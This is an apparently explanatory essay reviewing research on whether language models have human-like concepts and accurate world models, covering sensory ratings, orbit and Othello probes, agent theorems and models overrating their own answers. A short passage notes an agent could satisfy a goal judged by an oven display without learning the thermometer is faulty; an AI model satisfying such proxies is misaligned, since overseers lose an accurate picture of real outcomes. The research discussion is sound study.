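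However, rating is an easier task. The model only has to place a word on a scale chosen for it, and since the human ratings are public, some of them may have been in its training text.

In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o-mini on people's sensory and movement ratings of words, then compared which words the model and people treated as similar. The match rose from 0.19 to 0.72, and training on Dutch ratings alone raised the match for English words to 0.58. The training gave the model no new sensory experience, so it had either learned to express what it already knew or learned how people use the scale. Training in a question-and-answer format improved its ratings much less. A low rating score is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the knowledge, and a high score doesn't show that the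 model will use that knowledge in another kind of task.

The sensory gap that Xu, Peng and colleagues found has mostly closed in these ratings. Gemini 3 Flash reached 0.89 on the sensory features. Movement remains weak, with Gemini 3.1 Pro scoring 0.12 and the much smaller Gemma 3 12B scoring 0.69. The smaller model probably doesn't know more about movement. The experiment had only one movement feature, and the models may have interpreted the statement about it differently.

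### What text prediction alone can teach

Other experiments find a good deal of human-like structure in models trained only to predict text. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, studied LLaMA3-70B before any fine-tuning. They gave the model descriptions such as "Earth's natural satellite" and asked it for the word each one described. With 24 examples to show the format, it answered correctly 89% of the time. They then took the vector the model formed just before answering and treated it as the model's concept of the thing described.

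On a standard set of word pairs, the closeness of these vectors had a correlation of 0.78 with people's similarity ratings, compared with 0.46 for an older method that gives each word a single fixed vector. The vectors could also be used to sort objects into categories such as animals and food, with 91% accuracy, and to place them along particular scales, such as animals by speed or size. Over 52 such scales, the median correlation with people's ratings was 0.82.

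The results were weaker where people relied on sight. When people chose the odd one out of three pictures, the vectors predicted their choice 52% of the time. Guessing would give 33%, and disagreement between people limits any method to about 68%. The predictions were least accurate when people chose by colour or texture. The vectors also predicted brain activity in people looking at pictures, but they captured less of the activity in early visual areas than vectors based on human similarity judgments did.

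This can be consistent with the results of Chlapanis and colleagues because, as Xu, Zhang and colleagues point out, a model doesn't necessarily use these concepts when it generates ordinary text. A network could organize concepts much as people do and still list different things than people do for "justice".

Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, studied how a network learns to connect words with scenes. They trained small models from scratch on transcripts of conversations with young children, which include notes about what was happening. They gave each word two unrelated tokens, one for speech and one for the notes, so at the start of training nothing linked "book" in a note to "book" in speech.

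The test was whether a note about a book made the spoken word "book" easier to predict. Suppose that a child in the transcript says "I love this", and the model must supply the next word. If p₁ is the probability of "book" after a note that mentions a book, and p₂ its probability after a note that mentions a toy instead, the gain is

ln p₁ − ln p₂.

For example, if the matching note raises the probability from 0.02 to 0.10, the gain is about 1.6. The researchers averaged the gain over 100 nouns and many sentences. It grew during training in transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, but hardly at all in an older design called an LSTM. Early in training, the gain was largest for words whose two forms often occurred near each other. This relationship weakened as the gain kept growing, so the models were probably not just memorising which tokens go together.

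Wu, Ma and colleagues traced the link to attention heads, components that carry information from earlier tokens to where the network predicts the next one. Some heads in the middle layers specialised in carrying information from the note to the spoken word. Switching these off cut the probability of the right word by a factor of roughly 2.3, while switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads made almost no difference.

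The study calls this symbol grounding, but in the main experiment the "scene" is itself made of tokens that people wrote, so the heads connect words to other words. This is closer to relational grounding than to sensorimotor grounding. The researchers found a similar but weaker effect with photographs, though this doesn't settle whether images supply what text lacks.

### What blind people know about colour

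People born blind can learn a lot about colour without seeing it. The philosopher John Locke thought a blind person could learn that marigolds are yellow but could never really understand colour. According to the National Eye Institute's *Johns Hopkins upends adage that blind people lack deep knowledge* (2021), people born blind understand that two bananas are likely to be the same colour, and they know why. Liu, van Paridon and Lupyan (2025), in *Learning about color from language*, report that many also associate red with heat and blue with cold, much as sighted people do.

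Blind and sighted people differ mostly on particular facts. Trott's *Humans, LLMs, and the symbol grounding problem (pt. 2)* describes research in which blind people agreed less than sighted people about the colours of specific objects. Some said polar bears are black so that they can absorb heat in the cold. The reasoning is sensible, and polar bears do have black skin, but their fur is white.

Hauptman, Keil and colleagues, in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, asked 19 people born blind, 59 sighted people and GPT-4 to estimate how many colours various objects have, such as a fairy tale book and an instruction manual. Blind people reasoned from what the maker wanted, for example that bright colours hold a child's attention. On average, a blind person's estimates had a correlation of 0.59 with those of a sighted reference group, compared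 with 0.72 for another sighted person's. GPT-4's estimates had a correlation of about 0.5 with those of both the blind and the sighted participants. The model also gave more colours to objects whose colours serve a purpose, though this doesn't show that it reasoned about purposes. Hauptman and colleagues describe their version of GPT-4 as trained only on text, but Xu, Peng and colleagues count GPT-4 among the models that also learned from images, so text alone may not have produced this result.

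*Gestural and verbal evidence of conceptual representation differences* (2025) compares how blind and sighted people describe concepts, and is a closer human counterpart to the listing experiment. When blind people listed features freely, their knowledge overlapped considerably with sighted people's but differed in fine details, especially for animals. Lacking one sense evidently doesn't give people a radically different set of concepts.

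Trott warns against treating language models and blind people as alike. A blind person can feel a banana, get hungry, and be embarrassed by a badly chosen shirt, so language has to make up for only one missing sense. The research gives good reason to think that a system can learn a lot about colour from language, but it can't show that a system with no senses would do equally well. It is even weaker evidence about internal states, where the models' lists differed most from people's, because blind people have feelings of their own to draw on.

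### Different from people, or wrong?

These correlations measure how closely a model's answers match people's, which is not a direct measure of mistakes. There is no correct list of four properties for "justice", so a model that answers "law, court, fairness, equality" has said nothing false, even if most people would mention anger at being cheated. Chlapanis and colleagues' category of verbal associations also includes abstract words that describe the concept accurately, so a large share of verbal associations isn't necessarily a sign of shallow word-matching. On some questions, being less like people might be an advantage. For example, someone comparing the risks of flying and driving doesn't need a model whose answers reflect how vivid plane crashes are to people.

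Some gaps could still affect a decision. A model that knows about feelings but mentions them too rarely will probably leave out something relevant. Someone who asks what to consider before moving a parent into a care home might get a sound list of costs and legal steps, with nothing about the parent's shame or fear. The model would probably mention these if asked, but the person has to think of asking. This is a guess based on word lists, and four words about "dignity" may be a poor guide to how a model gives advice. Chatbots readily mention feelings when a user describes a loss.

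A language model's weak knowledge of movement would matter to a cook with an injured wrist who asks which kitchen jobs are safe. The answer depends on how each job strains the wrist, which recipes seldom mention. The rating experiments don't show how well current models would answer, because they tested ratings of how strongly words relate to movement, not knowledge of what a movement requires.

A model's knowledge of colour and texture depends largely on whether anyone has written down the relevant fact. Recipes say that caramel is ready when it turns amber, and a model can repeat that. If a cook asks about something that nobody has described, a model might make a plausible inference, as some blind people did about polar bears, and its explanation would sound just as good if the inference were wrong.

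General knowledge is not enough for some decisions. The *Consensus Paper* on abstract concepts gives the example of a person born blind, who may know that red is closer to orange than to green but still can't match a shirt to a pair of trousers by sight. They lack information about those particular clothes. A text-only model likewise lacks information about the chicken in somebody's pan, however good its concept of "cooked" is.

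The blind person knows about this limitation and can ask a friend. It is less clear that models keep track of theirs. When Hauptman and colleagues asked GPT-4 why it had chosen a certain number of colours for an instruction manual, its answer began "Most I've seen usually have a base color". This may only imitate how people explain themselves. By contrast, when Xu, Peng and colleagues asked a model how far "you" experience things by sensing or moving, it replied that a model has no body and can't.

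## Does skill show that a system has an accurate model of the world?

A language model might describe heat much as people do and still be wrong about how long a pan of oil takes to cool. Good performance is some evidence that a system's world model is accurate, but a system can also perform well by extending past patterns. Someone who predicts the tides correctly year after year presumably knows how tides work, but they could also be continuing the pattern in old records. That method would be little help to an engineer asking how a new harbour wall will change the tides.

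In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler worked out that each planet follows an ellipse with the sun at one focus. He could then predict where the planets would be, but not explain why they moved that way. Isaac Newton later derived Kepler's ellipses from a law of gravity that also covers tides and falling apples. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a neural network that predicts orbits has learned anything like Newton's law.

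### The inductive bias probe

The inductive bias probe tests how a network generalises from a few examples. An inductive bias is the kind of rule a learner tends to adopt when the data allow several. Suppose two people see the numbers 2, 4, 8, and one guesses that 16 comes next while the other guesses 14. Both guesses fit a sensible rule (doubling, or gaps that grow by two), and each suggests which rule that person had in mind.

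The steps are easiest to follow for the board game Othello:

1. The researchers choose a world model to test for. It defines the state of a situation, meaning the facts that determine what can happen next. In Othello the state is the arrangement of discs on the board, and different orders of moves can lead to the same arrangement.
2. They invent 100 examples in which the answer depends only on the state. For Othello they give each board a 0 or a 1 at random, so two games that arrive at the same board always get the same answer.
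3. They retrain a copy of the network on these examples and record its answers for other games.
4. They do this again with 99 more invented sets, using a fresh copy each time, and compare the answers.

Because the labels are random, no answer about a new board is right or wrong. What matters is which games the network treats alike. If its inductive bias is towards boards, it should give the same answer to two games that end in the same position, and should often give different answers to games that end in different positions. The two scores are

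R = P(same answer | same state)

D = 1 − P(same answer | different states).

Vafa and colleagues rescale both scores, R and D, so that 0 means the network's answers carry no information about the state and 1 is perfect. Both are needed because a network that answers 1 to every input gets a perfect R but a D of 0.

### A different law of gravity for every sample

For the orbits, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. It received the positions of up to ten planets at regular intervals and learned to predict the next positions. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in positions (R² > 0.9999). Even a hundred steps ahead, its squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming that each planet stays where it is.

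In Newtonian mechanics, the state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The probe showed that the network had little bias towards predictions based on this state. After retraining on small sets of examples, the network often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states, and different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state.

Vafa and colleagues then retrained the network to predict the force on each planet. Newton's law gives the force as

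F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance and G is a constant, so doubling the distance cuts the force to a quarter. The network's force predictions were poor. To find out what law they followed, the researchers used symbolic regression, in which software searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers. They took five random samples of the predictions and got five different formulas. One was

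F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)),

which doesn't include distance at all. By contrast, a very simple method, which bases each prediction on the two most similar training examples, led to Newton's law in all five samples when it received the true state.

That comparison slightly favours the simple method, which received each planet's mass directly. The network could hardly have inferred the mass from positions, because a planet's mass has almost no effect on its path around a much heavier star. Vafa and colleagues partly allowed for this by including two true force values from every test system in the training data. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both masses affect the motion. This time the formula was F ∝ m₁/eʳ, which does weaken with distance but is still wrong.

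They ran a smaller test on three language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received a planet's positions at 450 moments and the force at ten of them, and had to predict the remaining forces. Most of the answers were poor. All three models can state Newton's law, but the prompt described the numbers only as "outcomes", so the models had to infer that they were forces. The result is therefore not good evidence that the models lack the law. It resembles the gap between rating words and listing their properties, where models left out things they could report when asked.

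### Othello, and a walk along a line

Evidence from inside a network that plays Othello seems to support the opposite conclusion. In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board, and each move flips any opposing discs caught in a line between the new disc and another of the player's own. A list of moves records where each disc went but not which discs it flipped.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the best-known experiment, in which Li and colleagues trained a small transformer on lists of Othello moves without giving it the rules or showing it a board. They used probes to recover the whole board from the network's internal activity. When they edited that activity as if one disc had flipped, the network predicted moves that were legal on the edited board. This suggests that the network used its record of the board to choose moves. However, the probes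 were themselves small neural networks, so they might have done some of the computation needed to work out the board.

*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) rechecks this with linear probes, which only add up weighted activity and so can't compute much on their own. A linear probe distinguishes black discs from white ones with an accuracy of only 0.76 to 0.79, but its accuracy reaches 0.99 when it distinguishes the discs of the player about to move from the opponent's. The study also estimates how much of the board can be predicted from a summary of the moves that ignores flips. The linear probe recovered 92% of what the flips add to that prediction, so the network must have been computing flips.

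Vafa and colleagues nevertheless found a weak bias towards boards in their own Othello networks. The transformer's top prediction was legal 99.9% of the time, yet it scored 0.70 on R and 0.62 on D. An untrained transformer scored 0.71 and 0.84 after they trained it on the same invented examples, so learning to predict moves had not made the network generalise more according to the board. In the four other network designs they tried, training on moves raised R and lowered D.

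Their explanation is that the networks group together boards that allow the same next moves. Two positions can differ by several discs and still allow the same moves, and distinguishing them doesn't immediately help a network that only has to name a legal move. The transformer's D was 0.46 for pairs of boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 for other pairs, which fits this explanation. When the researchers retrained a network to output the full board, its boards often had some discs wrong but still allowed the right set of legal moves.

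These findings are more compatible than they look. If a probe is right about 99% of squares and its errors are independent, it will get every square right on only about half of all boards (0.99⁶⁴ ≈ 0.53). The two experiments also test different things. A network can have a good record of the board for predicting moves and still generalise by some other feature when it learns a new task from 100 examples. The record was also of some use for other tasks. When Vafa and colleagues retrained the transformer to identify which colour had more discs, it was right 96% of the time, compared with 75% for an untrained one.

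They also tried a much simpler world, in which a walker moves left, moves right or stays put on a line of two to five positions. The networks' bias towards the walker's position was strong on short lines and weaker on longer ones. With five positions, the transformer scored 0.48 on R and 0.68 on D, while the LSTM, an older design, scored 0.78 and 0.92. Every network's top prediction was always a legal move, but this was an easy test because staying put is always legal.

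Part of the disagreement about these games is over what "world model" means. *MetaOthello* (2026) explains that researchers who study the inside of networks often use the term for a representation of the current state, while in reinforcement learning it means a way to predict what happens next. Li and colleagues' experiment is good evidence that the network represents the current board, but much weaker evidence that it could work out where a series of moves would lead.

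### Can a better design recover Newton's law?

In *From Kepler to Newton* (February 2026), Liu, Sanborn and colleagues argued that the orbit network failed because of its design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token. At the start of training, the network has no information about which bins are close together and has to learn this from data. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues examined the trained network and found that it had only partly done so. A circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds. Without accurate distances, the network could hardly have computed a force that depends on distance.

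They made three changes:

- They gave the network coordinates as ordinary numbers, so nearby points were close from the start.
- They added small random errors to the positions in the training data. Without this, the network's own errors built up over a long prediction until the planet fell into the sun or flew off.
- They reduced the number of earlier positions the network could see, in some versions to only two.

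The last change comes from the form of Newton's laws. Over a short interval Δt, a planet's next position is approximately

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) − GM Δt² r(t)/|r(t)|³,

where r is now the planet's position relative to the sun and M is the sun's mass. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last bends its path towards the sun. Two positions are therefore enough, and a network that can see no others has to use something like the force.

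The first two changes improved the network's predictions but did not lead it to learn Newton's law. With 100 earlier positions as input, the network's activity encoded the size and shape of each ellipse with an R² of about 0.998, and the force with an R² of about 0.9. With only two positions, the R² was about 0.999 for the force and 0.9 for the ellipse. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues call the first a Keplerian world model and the second a Newtonian one. The Keplerian network also predicted orbits more accurately, because fitting a curve to many points averages out errors. Choosing the network with the best predictions would therefore have meant choosing the one that represented force less accurately.

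This is convincing evidence that transformers can learn Newtonian structure, but it has limitations. The researchers knew that two positions are enough because they knew Newton's laws, and someone studying an unknown phenomenon would not know where to set the limit. Their simulations were also simpler, with a single planet and the same solar mass in every system, so the network never had to infer masses. They used linear probes to look for the force inside the network, whereas Vafa and colleagues tested whether the network relied on the state when it learned something new. The Othello results suggest that a network could pass one of these tests and fail the other.

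The reply also makes "accurate" harder to define. Kepler's ellipses correctly describe undisturbed orbits, so a network that fits ellipses is not wrong about them. But its predictions would fail if a spacecraft fired its engine halfway through an orbit, because it would still be fitting an ellipse to points from before the burn. The force-based network could predict the new path correctly from the first two positions after the burn. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues also suspect that unfamiliar cases require knowledge of the mechanism, though they didn't test this.

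### Reaching a goal with a poor model

A system that chooses actions might need a better world model than one that only predicts orbits, because it has to anticipate the effects of what it does. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) tested this in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, using three systems that each had a component built to predict how a situation will change under different actions. The tasks were to swing up a pendulum, to swing up and balance a pole on a moving cart, and to reach a target with a jointed arm.

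To test the predictions, the two researchers gave the component a real sequence of actions and had it predict the system's internal states without access to the outcome. They then compared these predictions with the states the system formed from observations of what actually happened. Two of the systems, DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2, could earn high rewards using camera images even though these predictions became inaccurate within a few steps.

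TD-MPC2 also learns directly which actions tend to lead to high reward. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider removed the parts that had learned this and made the system plan with its predictions alone. On the pendulum and the cart, the versions that worked from camera images then performed far worse, so most of their skill had not come from predicting the consequences of actions. The versions with accurate predictions did as well as before. In another version of TD-MPC2, which its developers had trained on 30 tasks, prediction accuracy had no detectable relationship with reward across tasks (a correlation of −0.11).

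People have skills like this too. A cook may know when to turn the pancakes without being able to predict what would happen on a hotter stove.

### What success at many goals requires

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved that if an agent succeeds at enough different long-range goals in one environment, an accurate model of that environment can be recovered from its choices.

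The environment in the theorem is a set of states and a set of at least two actions. Taking an action in one state leads to another state with some probability P, and the list of all these probabilities is what the researchers mean by a world model. Imagine a kitchen robot that tosses pancakes, where P is the chance that a toss lands flat in the pan. The theorem assumes that

- the kitchen has a finite number of possible states;
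- it is stationary, meaning that the probabilities don't change over time, so the pan never wears out;
- the robot observes the full state; and
- every state is reachable from every other, so after any mishap the robot can get back to a pan with a pancake in it.

The theorem also assumes that the agent never chooses at random. A goal is either a chain of steps, such as landing a toss and then reaching the sink, or a choice between such chains. The goal depth n is the number of steps in the longest chain. For a failure rate d, the agent's chance of achieving each goal must be at least 1 − d times the best achievable chance. If the best possible robot would achieve a goal half the time, a robot with d = 0.1 must achieve it at least 45% of the time.

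Under these assumptions, anyone who can set the agent goals and watch what it chooses can estimate every P with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − d))).

The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose the robot can meet its goal in two ways: it can press a green button and then land at most k of its next 50 tosses, or press a red button and then land more than k. It should press the button for the more likely result, which is red when k is low. As k increases, the robot switches to green at about the typical number of successful tosses. If it switches at 35, P is about 35/50, or 0.7. An imperfect robot may switch a little early or late, which is why the error depends on d. Fifty tosses correspond to a depth of 101, with one step for the button and two for each toss.

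For n = 101 and d = 0.1, the bound at P = 0.5 is

√(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / (100 × 0.9)) ≈ 0.075.

The estimate of an even chance would therefore fall between about 0.43 and 0.57. Richens and colleagues also tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumptions, but the recovered probabilities were still fairly accurate on average, and they became more accurate as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) also assumes good average performance instead of success at every goal, and proves that an agent with low average loss over suitable families of prediction tasks must keep an internal state that predicts outcomes.

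### Rare events

The bound is much looser, relative to the probability, for unlikely outcomes. At P = 0.01, with the same n and d, it is about 0.015, which is larger than P. If one toss in a hundred sets fire to a tea towel, the theorem doesn't rule out a competent robot that acts as if the fire were impossible, or more than twice as likely as it is. The table also gives the goal depth at which the bound would shrink to a tenth of P.

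| True probability P | Largest error at n = 101, d = 0.1 | Error as a share of P | Depth for an error of P/10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.075 | 15% | about 220 |
| 0.1 | 0.045 | 45% | about 2,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.015 | 148% | about 22,000 |
| 0.001 | 0.005 | 471% | about 222,000 |

The required depth grows roughly in proportion to 1/P. These are worst cases, and an agent may know far more about fires than its success requires, but its success alone doesn't show that it does. Richens and colleagues also note that an imperfect agent need not learn every unlikely transition.

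The theorem also assumes that the agent can always return to where it was and face the same risk repeatedly. A serious accident, such as a fire that destroys a kitchen, can make this impossible. The theorem therefore guarantees least about rare, irreversible events, which are often the ones people most want an adviser to understand.

### Agents judged on immediate effects

Richens and colleagues also proved that if an agent's goals all concern the very next state, its choices place no limit on what any of the probabilities could be, even if it makes the best possible choice every time.

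For example, suppose an agent has to choose between putting a lid on a burning pan and covering it with a damp cloth. It only needs to know which is more likely to put out the fire. It would choose the lid if the lid works 90% of the time and the cloth 10%, and also if the figures are 6% and 5%. With longer goals, it has to distinguish these cases. If it can either tackle the fire or leave and call the fire brigade, it needs to know whether the lid usually works.

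Much of the advice that chatbots give resembles the short-range case, since reviewers and users often judge an answer immediately. A model could earn excellent ratings by recommending the better of two options, even if it estimates the value of each poorly. Those ratings are even weaker evidence of an accurate world model than the success of the agent in the theorem, which depends on whether the fire goes out.

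The result shows only that such an agent doesn't need a world model. A language model may still have one, since it has learned from a lot of text about fires, but a good record of one-off answers is weak evidence that it does. A better test of whether the model understands pan fires is to ask for a plan with several steps, check what happens at each step, and change the circumstances halfway through.

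### Agents that can't see everything

Real agents rarely observe the full state of their surroundings. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of the state and may choose at random, as long as their failure rate is below one half. It also shows that goals with two alternatives are enough to recover the probabilities.

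The extension to partly hidden environments defines success by the true state, so an agent can achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has. Cifuentes points out that the result fails if goals refer only to what the agent observes. If every state looked the same, an agent could achieve such goals perfectly and know nothing about the environment. This limit matters for any system whose developers judge it by what appears on its screen. For example, an agent whose goal is to make an oven's display read 180 °C may never need to learn that the thermometer is faulty.

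*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, June 2026) considers agents that enter one of several environments without being told which. Such an agent sees the current state but has to work out everything else from its own history. Suppose a robot has to cool a pan quickly on a black glass hob. Switching the hob off may be enough if it is an induction model, but the surface of an older electric one stays hot, so the robot should move the pan. The two hobs look the same, so the robot can only choose correctly if it remembers something that distinguishes them, such as how fast the last pan heated up.

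Yamin and colleagues prove that a successful agent's memory must separate the two cases if its loss, compared with the best possible agent, stays below

½ × ρ × γᵀ × g

in every environment. Here ρ is the minimum chance that a nearly optimal agent reaches the situation at all, g is the cost of the wrong action there, and γᵀ is a discount for how late the situation may arise. With ρ = 0.8, γᵀ = 0.9 and g = 10 points, the threshold is 3.6 points. If the agent reaches the hob only one time in a hundred, the threshold drops to 0.045 points, so an agent could be very good overall and still not tell the hobs apart. As with the tea towel, success shows little about what rarely comes up.

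An agent can tell two hobs apart without knowing how either one works. Yamin and colleagues show that an observer could recover the local probabilities from the agent's memory if the memory also held enough information to predict how well each action would serve a wide range of test goals. But they assume the memory holds this information, and the agent's success doesn't show that it does.

### One task or many

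A system can be capable without an accurate model of the world. The orbit network predicted orbits very well, and TD-MPC2 could swing up a pendulum with a poor model of how pendulums move. *General agents need world models*, a summary of Richens and colleagues' work for general readers, therefore goes too far when it concludes that there is "no capability without understanding". Their theorem requires success at many goals over many steps, and its companion result describes perfectly capable agents that need no model at all.

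"Understanding" also implies more than the proof shows. Someone could in principle write an enormous table that lists the right action for every goal and history. An observer could recover the probabilities by looking up the same bets in the table, but most people wouldn't say that the table understands anything. Richens and colleagues say that they haven't shown that an agent uses its model to plan, and that they make no claims about what it knows in a deeper sense.

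Still, the experiments are consistent with the theorem. A network can do a single task in many ways, some of which rely on a badly wrong picture of the environment. It can predict the next position without representing a force, or name a legal move without tracking every disc. Each additional goal rules out some of these shortcuts, and long chains of steps rule out more, because small errors about what an action does add up. The 30 tasks in Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider's study didn't have this effect, probably because each simulated body had only a few goals, rather than many long-range goals in one environment.

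It is unclear what this implies for language models. Predicting text is a far more varied task than predicting orbits, since the text includes physics textbooks, repair manuals and arguments about both, and a shortcut that works for one kind of text may fail for another. But the theorem is about reaching goals, so it doesn't apply to predicting text. It comes closer to applying when a model works as an agent over many steps and has to succeed at a wide range of tasks, although no real setting meets all of the theorem's assumptions.

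Even then, success is evidence of an accurate model only of the environment where the agent succeeded, including for a superintelligent system. An agent that completes hundreds of long and varied programming projects must have a good model of files, compilers and tests. It could still have a poor model of hot oil, because none of those projects depended on how oil behaves. The theorem also doesn't cover how well an agent would cope if the environment changed. An earlier proof by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt shows that coping with such changes requires a causal model. A robot that has mastered one kitchen might have to relearn which tosses land flat when somebody replaces the pan.

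## How does learning from records of other people's actions lead to bad decisions?

Cooks usually check a cake before taking it out of the oven, so when a story mentions that someone took a cake out, the cake is probably done. A system that learns from such stories will learn to associate taking a cake out with the cake being done. But if a kitchen robot takes a cake out at a random moment, its own action is no evidence that the cake is done.

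A robot that thought otherwise would be confusing conditioning with intervention. Conditioning means updating beliefs on an event that one has observed. Intervention means setting a variable by one's own choice, which gives no evidence about the variable's usual causes. The computer scientist Judea Pearl marks an intervention with the do-operator. Suppose 95% of the cakes that people take out are done, but at a random moment only 20% of the cakes in ovens are. Then

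P(done | taken out) = 0.95

P(done | do(taken out)) = 0.2,

where the lower figure is the one that applies to the robot. To work out the effect of an intervention, one draws a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects and deletes the arrows that lead into the action. Here that removes the arrow from the state of the cake to the decision to take it out. The arrows leading out of the action stay, so the robot can still predict that the cake will stop baking. The state of the cake is a confounder, a hidden factor that influences both an action and its outcome, such as how the first slice tastes.

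### The prize and the frog

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, show how this confusion can mislead a system that imitates an expert. In their example, a prize is equally likely to be in either of two boxes, and the other box contains a frog. The expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model learns from recordings that show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not how the expert knew. The model then has to choose a box itself.

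Let Θ be the box with the prize and A the box that gets opened. The expert opened each box half the time, so the model picks one at random, say box 1. If it conditions on its own pick, Bayes' rule gives

P(Θ = 1 | A = 1) = (1 × ½) / (1 × ½ + 0 × ½) = 1,

and it expects the prize with certainty. It would have been just as certain about box 2. If it treats the pick as an intervention, the pick carries no news about where the prize is, and

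P(prize | do(A = 1)) = 1 × ½ + 0 × ½ = ½,

which is correct.

The expert doesn't have to be perfect. If the expert opens the right box 90% of the time, then

P(Θ = 1 | A = 1) = (0.9 × ½) / (0.9 × ½ + 0.1 × ½) = 0.9.

The model now predicts success with probability 0.9, the expert's success rate, but still succeeds only half the time because its actual performance depends on the information it has. With ten boxes and the same expert, it would still predict 0.9 but succeed one time in ten.

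The prediction of 0.9 is exactly right about the expert, so a larger model or more of the same recordings wouldn't help, as Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) point out in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*.

The model may not learn from its failures even if it can keep trying. Ortega and colleagues tested this with five simulated slot machines, one of which paid out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert played the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. In three runs of 20 rounds, an imitator that conditioned on its own plays settled on a wrong machine twice, while one that treated its plays as interventions found the best machine every time.

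Losing didn't correct the error because playing a machine raised the imitator's confidence in it more than a loss reduced it. The expert is six times as likely to play a machine if it is the best one (0.6/0.1), so each time the imitator plays a machine, that machine seems six times as likely to be the best, relative to any other. A loss should make it a third as likely (0.25/0.75), so playing a machine and losing still doubles its relative odds.

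### From a guess to a finding

In text, the hidden factor is often what the writer knew. Douglas and colleagues give the example of a language model that is unsure who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". The guess then becomes part of the text from which the model predicts the next words. In training text, people who name a paper's author have usually checked, so the name is good evidence of who wrote it. The model may therefore go on to write as if Maxwell were known to be the author.

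Ortega and colleagues derive that a model can treat the user's words as evidence about what the user knows, but should not treat its own words as evidence about anything hidden from it. An ordinary language model receives both as tokens, and nothing built in makes it treat them differently. If a cook asks why a sauce split, the model might first say that the heat was probably too high, then treat that guess as evidence of a faulty hob and end by advising the cook to replace it.

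Several recent experiments test whether models overrate what they have already written. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025), Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues asked Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes was right for a city, and then asked again. Sometimes the model could see its first answer, and sometimes the researchers had replaced it with "xx". Seeing the answer gave the model no new information about the city, yet it changed its mind only 13% of the time when the answer was visible, compared with 32.5% when it was hidden. When it received no advice, its confidence was about 21 percentage points too high with the answer visible and almost exactly right with it hidden.

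The effect disappeared when the researchers attributed the first answer to another model. This doesn't fit the simplest version of the theory, in which any confident statement counts as evidence. Kumaran and colleagues attribute the bias to a drive for self-consistency. But the models could also have learned from text that people who give an answer usually have a reason for it and stand by it, which would be closer to the prize-or-frog error. The same models also gave too much weight to advice that contradicted their answers, so the bias isn't simply a general resistance to changing them.

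Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, placed each of the four options of a multiple-choice question either in the model's turn of the conversation or in the user's, and asked the model how likely that option was to be correct. Six open-weight models were on average 16 to 27 percentage points more confident when the answer appeared in their own turn, depending on how the researchers measured confidence. For GPT-5.2 the difference was 8 to 22 points. Only one option can be right, so a model's confidence in the four should add up to 100%. For answers in the model's turn, the average total was between about 198% and 315%.

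Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that a model implicitly treats having given an answer as evidence that it was confident. That would be the same mistake as inferring the location of the prize from one's own pick, and here the model hadn't even made the pick. Their remedy, presenting the model's answer as the user's before asking about it, made the models' confidence more accurate.

A forced answer can also affect a model's answers to other questions. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, made 22 open-weight models answer yes or no to questions such as whether chess is a sport, then asked something else about chess. The forced word shifted the next answer, and removing a single pattern from the network's activity eliminated at least 83% of the shift in every model. However, the main version of the experiment asked the models to answer as a random adult in a survey. A person's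 opinion on one question is evidence about their other opinions, so some shift would be correct.

Models sometimes correct or ignore false statements in their own text instead of building on them. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) inserted errors into models' written reasoning and let the models continue. They corrected the error without prompting in 27% of cases, and in some others they ignored it and still reached the right answer. But *Contextual Drag* (2026) reports that on a number puzzle, a wrong draft generally kept influencing models' reasoning even when they had correctly judged it wrong, although some of the Nemotron models largely overcame this.

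### Expecting other people's mistakes

A model's own actions can also mislead it about how well it will act later. Douglas and colleagues illustrate this with a card game in which a player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win. A player who starts with a heart wins half the time, whatever they choose next, and any other sequence loses.

Suppose a model learns from people who choose at random. Of those who start with a diamond, only a quarter go on to choose two more, so the share of winners who started with a diamond is

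P(diamond first | win) = (½ × ¼) / (½ × ¼ + ½ × ½) = ⅓.

A model that imitates the winners therefore starts with a heart two times out of three. This would make sense if it played the remaining rounds at random. But after a first diamond, it would always choose two more, because every winner in that position did. It usually avoids the best plan, three diamonds, because most people who started that plan failed to finish it.

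Douglas and colleagues found that retraining a model on its own games improved its play at noughts and crosses. When the model played first against random opponents, its average score rose from 0.71 to 0.83 after two rounds of retraining, with a win worth 1 and a draw ½.

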